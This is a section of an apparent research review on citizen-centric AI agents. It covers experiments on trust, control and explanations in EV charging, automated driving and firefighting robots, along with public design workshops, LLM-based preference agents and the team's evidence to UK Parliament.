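In *Balancing Autonomy and Automation* (Attig, Flintrop and colleagues, 2025), 50 people with experience of electric cars imagined a long trip for which an agent had planned the charging stops. They had no control over the plan, some control or a lot, and received a little or a lot of information about the agent's reasons. With more control, people felt more autonomous and had a better experience, including seeing the agent as more cooperative. The study found no effect from the amount of information, but it could easily have missed a small one with 50 participants, fewer than the 70 planned in an earlier abstract.

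Information did affect trust in *Enhancing Trust in Smart Charging Agents* (Attig, Schrills and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, 57 people watched a simple algorithm repeatedly calculate the cost of charging, and the researchers varied how much of the underlying information they could see. Those who saw more reported more trust but were no better at estimating the costs themselves. The researchers warn of an "explainability pitfall", in which people trust an agent more because it shows its workings, whether or not they understand them. This is worse for calibrating trust than if the information had no effect.

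### Automated cars and firefighting robots

Two experiments from 2025 studied control and information in situations where mistakes would be more serious. In *Information vs situation*, researchers at Uppsala University showed 206 drivers pictures and descriptions of two journeys in an automated car. In one, another car cut in dangerously on a motorway. In the other, the automated car slowed for no visible reason on a quiet suburban street, and a school then came into view. Half of the drivers saw only a navigation display and the speed. The others saw all the data the car was processing and what it recommended. For each journey, the drivers chose what they would do, from taking over the driving to looking at their phone, and the researchers converted the answers into levels of autonomy from 0 to 3.

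More information raised trust a little, mainly after something unexpected had happened. When the car slowed near the hidden school, the effect was 0.21 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap between the groups). That was the only scene in which the better-informed drivers gave the car more autonomy. On the motorway they trusted it more but were no more willing to leave the driving to it. The setting mattered far more than the display. The same people gave the car much less autonomy on the motorway than in the suburbs.

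Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, had 72 people supervise simulated firefighting robots. Each robot scored how morally sensitive a decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, using a formula fitted to people's ratings of similar situations. For sending in a firefighter to rescue a victim, the score was

M = 6.47 − 0.05R − 1.91T − 0.48D

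where R is the number of minutes before the building might collapse, T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. (Otherwise T and D are 0.) With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the source, the score is 4.47. The less autonomous robot passed decisions above 3.5 to the human, so it would pass on this one. The more autonomous robot did so only above 5.0, so it would decide for itself. Participants worked with both robots and could overrule either one's choice of who should decide.

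The less autonomous robot left 71% of decisions to people, and the more autonomous one left 19%. People rated the less autonomous robot higher on moral trust, meaning how ethical and sincere it seemed (5.81 against 5.44 out of 7). Their trust in the two robots' competence did not differ significantly. Only 38 of the 72 people noticed that one robot left more decisions to them. Of those, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 the other, and five had no preference.

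The explanations did not significantly change either kind of trust. But when the robots listed the possible good and bad consequences of each option, people took decisions away from them more often than when the robots gave no extra information or showed how much each factor had contributed to the score.

### Why the results differ

The two charging experiments on control may conflict less than they seem to. In the 2023 experiment, even the automatic agent gave people a veto, whereas one version of the 2025 agent gave them no say. People may mainly want some say, which would also fit the popularity of confirmation texts among the users who let Tariff Agent switch for them. The 2025 results do not settle this, because Attig and colleagues report that more control was better but do not report the effect of going from no control to some separately from the effect of going from some to a lot.

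In the firefighting experiment, a veto was not enough for everyone. People could overrule both robots but still gave more moral trust to the one that left more decisions to them. The task is a likely reason, since delayed charging might make someone late to meet friends, while sending in a firefighter puts another person's life at risk. But neither charging experiment on control reported a measure of trust, so the difference between the experiments could also come from what the researchers asked.

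The best evidence that stakes matter comes from the automated car study, because the same people judged both journeys. But the motorway journey differed from the suburban one in speed, traffic and the kind of unexpected event, as well as in danger. Drivers' trust was fairly consistent between the two journeys, while the autonomy they allowed varied more. If a personal agent asks its owner only once how much freedom it should have, the answer may therefore suit overnight charging but not a motorway trip with little range left.

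The measured effect of an explanation depends on what researchers measure and what kind of information the explanation gives. In the experiment on charging costs, more information raised trust without improving people's estimates. In the firefighting experiment, a list of consequences left trust unchanged but led people to step in more. Of these explanations, that list is the closest to what Stein and Yazdanpanah recommend, while the breakdown of factors is closer to the technical annotation they consider insufficient. The result therefore gives their position some support, though it comes from a single simulated task. It doesn't show that people made better decisions, because there was no agreed right answer about who should decide, and people rescued about the same share of victims whichever explanation they saw.

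## What do members of the public want from future AI agents?

Experiments such as Bid2Charge, the electricity-bidding game, start with an agent that researchers have already chosen to build. Bid2Charge can show which way of bidding works best for people, but not whether drivers want to bid at all. Stein's team kept testing its own designs, but in late 2024 it also began AI Otherwise, a study that asked people to invent their own agents. Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* that the public should take part throughout the design process, not just when there is something to evaluate.

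### The 2022 workshop

At the team's earlier workshop, in September 2022, professionals from 15 organisations discussed uses for Stein and Yazdanpanah's personal-agent design. Two were cleaner transport and home energy, which the programme already studied. A third was audio services, which would let people talk to their agents. These services might also use sound to work out what someone is doing, and adjust the heating or book transport to suit. Stein and Yazdanpanah acknowledge that this raises extra privacy and safety problems. The last use was a recommender system that would help people find services through contacts they trust.

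The group also proposed research on explanations for developers and end users. It wanted researchers to separate essential features from desirable ones in each setting, because people's tolerance of failure varies. People may forgive a small error in a map app when looking for a restaurant, but few would forgive one in healthcare. The participants also wanted social scientists and lawyers to help study which auditing tools and standards would work, since trust depends partly on who is collecting the data.

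Stein and Yazdanpanah add that they presented the concept to non-experts at outreach events and received feedback on what people expected. They do not report the feedback.

### Agents made of Lego and Play-Doh

The AI Otherwise workshops focused on non-experts. Eight people attended the first, on 5 December 2024, and six attended the second, on 15 January 2025. Both were held in Southampton, and participants included legal experts, students, priests, journalists and retirees. CCAIS's workbook documenting the results, *AI Otherwise*, gives these dates, although Schneiders and colleagues date the whole series to 2025.

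Participants built models of the agents they would like, using materials such as Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cuttings. They also completed two stories set in 2035. In one, they woke to find that something extraordinary had happened with their agent, and in the other, something awful. Stories let people describe consequences without knowing how the technology would work. Because the second story required everyone to imagine something going wrong, the answers can show what people worry about but not how much.

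Schneiders and colleagues count 14 artefacts, while the workbook has 15 entries. These are some of them:

| Agent | What it would do | What its creator emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Robot for carers | Clean, unlock the door, make calls and tell the family that all is well | One grandparent's full-time care of the other |
| Cat-like companion | Chat, cheer its owner up, turn on lights and look after real cats | Support for people who find it hard to communicate |
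| Assistant for older adults | Let two disabled friends who live apart feel that they are skiing together in Switzerland | Activities they can no longer do, and an agent that looks unthreatening |
| Faith-based assistant | Check religious teachings against religious writings | Less misinformation and misinterpretation |
| Home assistant | Do housework, filter scam calls and teach repairs | How the company would store and protect personal data |
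| Real Life Santa | Choose and deliver a present, given a budget and some facts about the recipient | Help for busy people, who would hire it instead of buying it |

Of the 15 entries, six are mainly about health, diet or companionship, and none plans a car's charging stops, books a taxi or manages an energy bill, the tasks the programme has studied most. This does not mean people reject such agents, because the task asked for a physical model made of Play-Doh, which favours robots and pets over software such as a route planner.

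Participants disagreed about whether an agent should look human. One gave a home assistant a human shape so that it could get into places other robots cannot. Another, who designed a companion to combat loneliness, imagined humanoid robots with facial features. But the creator of the assistant for older adults insisted that it not look human at all, and someone else wanted robots made of metal or hard plastic.

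The robot for carers also reveals a gap in the programme's design. Each personal agent represents one citizen, but this robot would serve the carer, the person receiving care and the rest of the family. If a grandfather did not want his children to know he had skipped lunch, the robot would have to choose between his privacy and their peace of mind. Learning each person's preferences more accurately would not settle which should come first.

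The project used reflexive thematic analysis to identify what people value, according to team member Beining Zhang's web page, *AI Otherwise Workshop* (2024). Researchers using this method group what participants said into themes and examine how their own views affect the grouping. Neither the workbook nor the 2026 paper sets out the themes, so for now participants' values have to be inferred from individual comments like those above. CCAIS's *AI Otherwise* project page lists a further workshop in May 2025 and describes the study as ongoing.

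### Experts judge the inventions

On 30 January 2025 the team took the models to a workshop at the Royal Society in London, to which CCAIS had invited practitioners, policymakers and academics (*Citizen-Centric AI Systems Stakeholder Workshop*, 2025). The 43 participants, who included government officials, AI experts and staff of companies and charities, split into five groups, each with a copy of the workbook and two or three of the models. Each group placed its agents on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 to show when it thought they could be developed and deployed. The groups also considered whether the agents would work in real life, how to improve them, and what infrastructure and resources they would need.

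The published accounts don't give the dates that the groups chose, so their forecasts can't be checked. CCAIS's *Citizen-Centric Artificial Intelligence Systems Workshop 2025* (2025) describes the obstacles they raised, many of which were not technological. The main concern about flying agents, such as a bird-like parcel carrier from the second workshop, was the infrastructure around them. For agents that check facts, it was who decides what counts as a fact. The faith-based assistant would face this problem acutely, because believers who share a scripture often disagree about what it means. The groups also asked who would be at fault if an agent hurt someone.

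Participants in London called for regulation more than for any other remedy, although some worried that it would hamper innovation or that officials know too little about AI. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, because the participants were mostly professionals and the strongest calls came from a morning session that followed a talk on AI's environmental harms.

### Three difficulties with the method

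Schneiders and colleagues mainly discuss the difficulties of running such workshops and say little about which agents people wanted. The first difficulty is keeping people involved. Recruiting a varied group is hard, and participants should see what comes of their work and gain more from it than a shopping voucher. Otherwise the workshops risk becoming "participation washing", in which an organisation appears to involve the public but gives it no real influence.

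Each workshop had new participants, which brought in more points of view but meant that the people who made the models were not there when the experts judged them. A London group that misunderstood a model could check only the workbook, because the creator was not there to explain which features mattered and which were decoration. The team also could not learn whether the creators would change their designs after hearing the experts' objections. Schneiders and colleagues now recommend involving the same people from the first ideas through to any finished system.

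Another difficulty is that participants may not know what researchers mean by an "agent", or whether a long chain of if-then rules counts as AI. The team therefore opened both Southampton workshops with a short introduction to good and bad examples of current AI and what the technology might lead to. Schneiders and colleagues admit that this introduction may have influenced participants, and that a team from a computer science department is not objective.

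Their remedy is to stay aware of their own biases, which is sensible but cannot show how large the effect was. For example, if the introduction mentioned a data leak, that might be why a participant later raised a concern about data. Asking people to sketch an agent both before and after the introduction would give some indication of the effect's size. The most specific ideas are the least likely to have come from the researchers. The robot for carers came from one family's situation, and another participant took the idea of a talking portrait from the Harry Potter films.

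The remaining difficulty is turning imagined agents into systems that engineers can build. The London workshop was a first attempt, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest following it with feasibility studies, prototypes and repeated feedback on each artefact. They also want to assess each idea against what is technically possible, what is ethical and what society needs, which involves deciding which part of the idea to keep. For instance, the skiing assistant was supposed to stimulate every part of the body. An engineer might conclude that a shared session with virtual-reality headsets would give the two friends most of what they wanted, but the friends themselves would need to confirm that.

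### Agents that people can talk to

Large language models are one way to let people express such wishes in their own words. CCAIS's *Towards Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a proposal by Zhaoxing Li, Stein and Yazdanpanah to use these models in the personal-agent design. The proposal's central features are easier interaction, two-way feedback, and participation that can change over time.

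Two-way feedback means the citizen can correct the system and the system can explain its decisions in return. For example, a driver might tell her charging agent, "Not that road again, my son gets carsick on it." A planner that learns only from a fixed list of features, such as cost and speed, cannot record her reason. An agent built on a language model could store it, reply that the other road takes 20 minutes longer, and ask whether to avoid the winding road only when her son is in the car.

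The proposal lists unsolved problems, including how to model individuals, protect their interests, keep the system secure and explain what it does. An explanation in plain English may not reveal how the system reached its decision. At the London workshop, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind said that people can follow a system more easily if its parts exchange messages in ordinary language, but still cannot see how each part produces them.

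CCAIS presents the proposal as a framework and does not report testing it with citizens. The group's most closely related measurements come from the smart-home assistant AdaHome and did not involve users either.

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), a study at University College London, comes closer to testing whether people can shape a language-model agent to represent them. Fell worked with 12 people on agents for home energy. Each person answered a survey about their values, personality, home and attitudes, and a language model turned the answers into a description for the agent to follow. In an interview lasting about an hour, the person corrected the description, tried out the agent and refined it. The person and the agent then separately answered questions about five energy scenarios, including smart charging and interruptions to the power supply.

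Most participants came to feel that their agent represented them well, and some thought it expressed their preferences better than they could. But the agents' answers matched the participants' only some of the time. The agents were also more decisive than the participants and more similar to one another. That similarity could matter on a large scale if, for example, thousands of household agents all chose the same cheap hour to charge cars and created a new peak in demand.

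Fell argues that helping to build an agent can lead people to trust it too much. The study's results are consistent with this but cannot establish it, because all 12 participants helped with the design and no comparison group used ready-made agents. Some mismatches may also reflect people's own uncertainty, since few have firm views on energy. Even so, the result is a warning for AI Otherwise, because participants' satisfaction with an agent they helped design would not show that it serves them well.

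Before they began, all of Fell's participants wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with permission, though some could imagine giving it more freedom once it had earned their trust. Several doubted they could trust an agent from a self-interested provider such as an energy supplier.

### What the team told Parliament

The team first offered its ideas to Parliament in May 2024, before the public workshops. *Written evidence submitted by The Citizen-Centric AI Systems Team*, by Kiden, Yazdanpanah and Stein, recommended a framework for government use of AI to the Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises public spending. The framework's four principles are the four properties from the 2023 paper, adapted to public services. The recommendations include building these principles into the government's purchasing rules and giving citizens simple ways to question decisions and complain.

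The researchers say that stakeholder workshops in 2022 and 2023 refined the framework, but they don't identify any resulting changes. The 2023 workshop, held at the Royal Society on 23 November, included a talk on giving people power over AI (Tennison, 2023, *Citizen-Centric AI*). Participants in both workshops came from industry, universities, government and charities, so the evidence mainly reflects professional opinion.

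Sarah Kiden, who leads the AI Otherwise study, appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, on 29 October 2025. According to the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), she said that people's worries about agents in 2035 were much the same as their worries about AI now, namely data protection and responsibility. Some participants also doubted the value of the exercise, saying that researchers were always running such sessions but large technology companies decided what to deploy.

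This objection is more basic than any of the three difficulties in the 2026 paper, because better workshops would not resolve it. Kiden replied that governments can impose requirements on companies, giving the example of the European Union's rule on USB-C charging ports, which led Apple to abandon its own connector on new phones. Kiden also argued that responsibility can attach to each stage of a system's life. For instance, a public body could refuse to buy an AI system unless the developer met certain conditions.

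Another witness, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, cited the institute's survey research. In it, 72% of people said regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, 10 percentage points more than two years earlier. When asked what they meant by regulation, people mentioned having someone other than the developers decide whether AI is safe, and powers to remove unsafe products.

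Kiden's recommendations include more money for public engagement and AI literacy, and closer links between technologists and policymakers (CCAIS, 2026). Kiden told the committee that regulation seems to come in when a system is already in use, and that the conversation may need to start while people are still deciding what to build.
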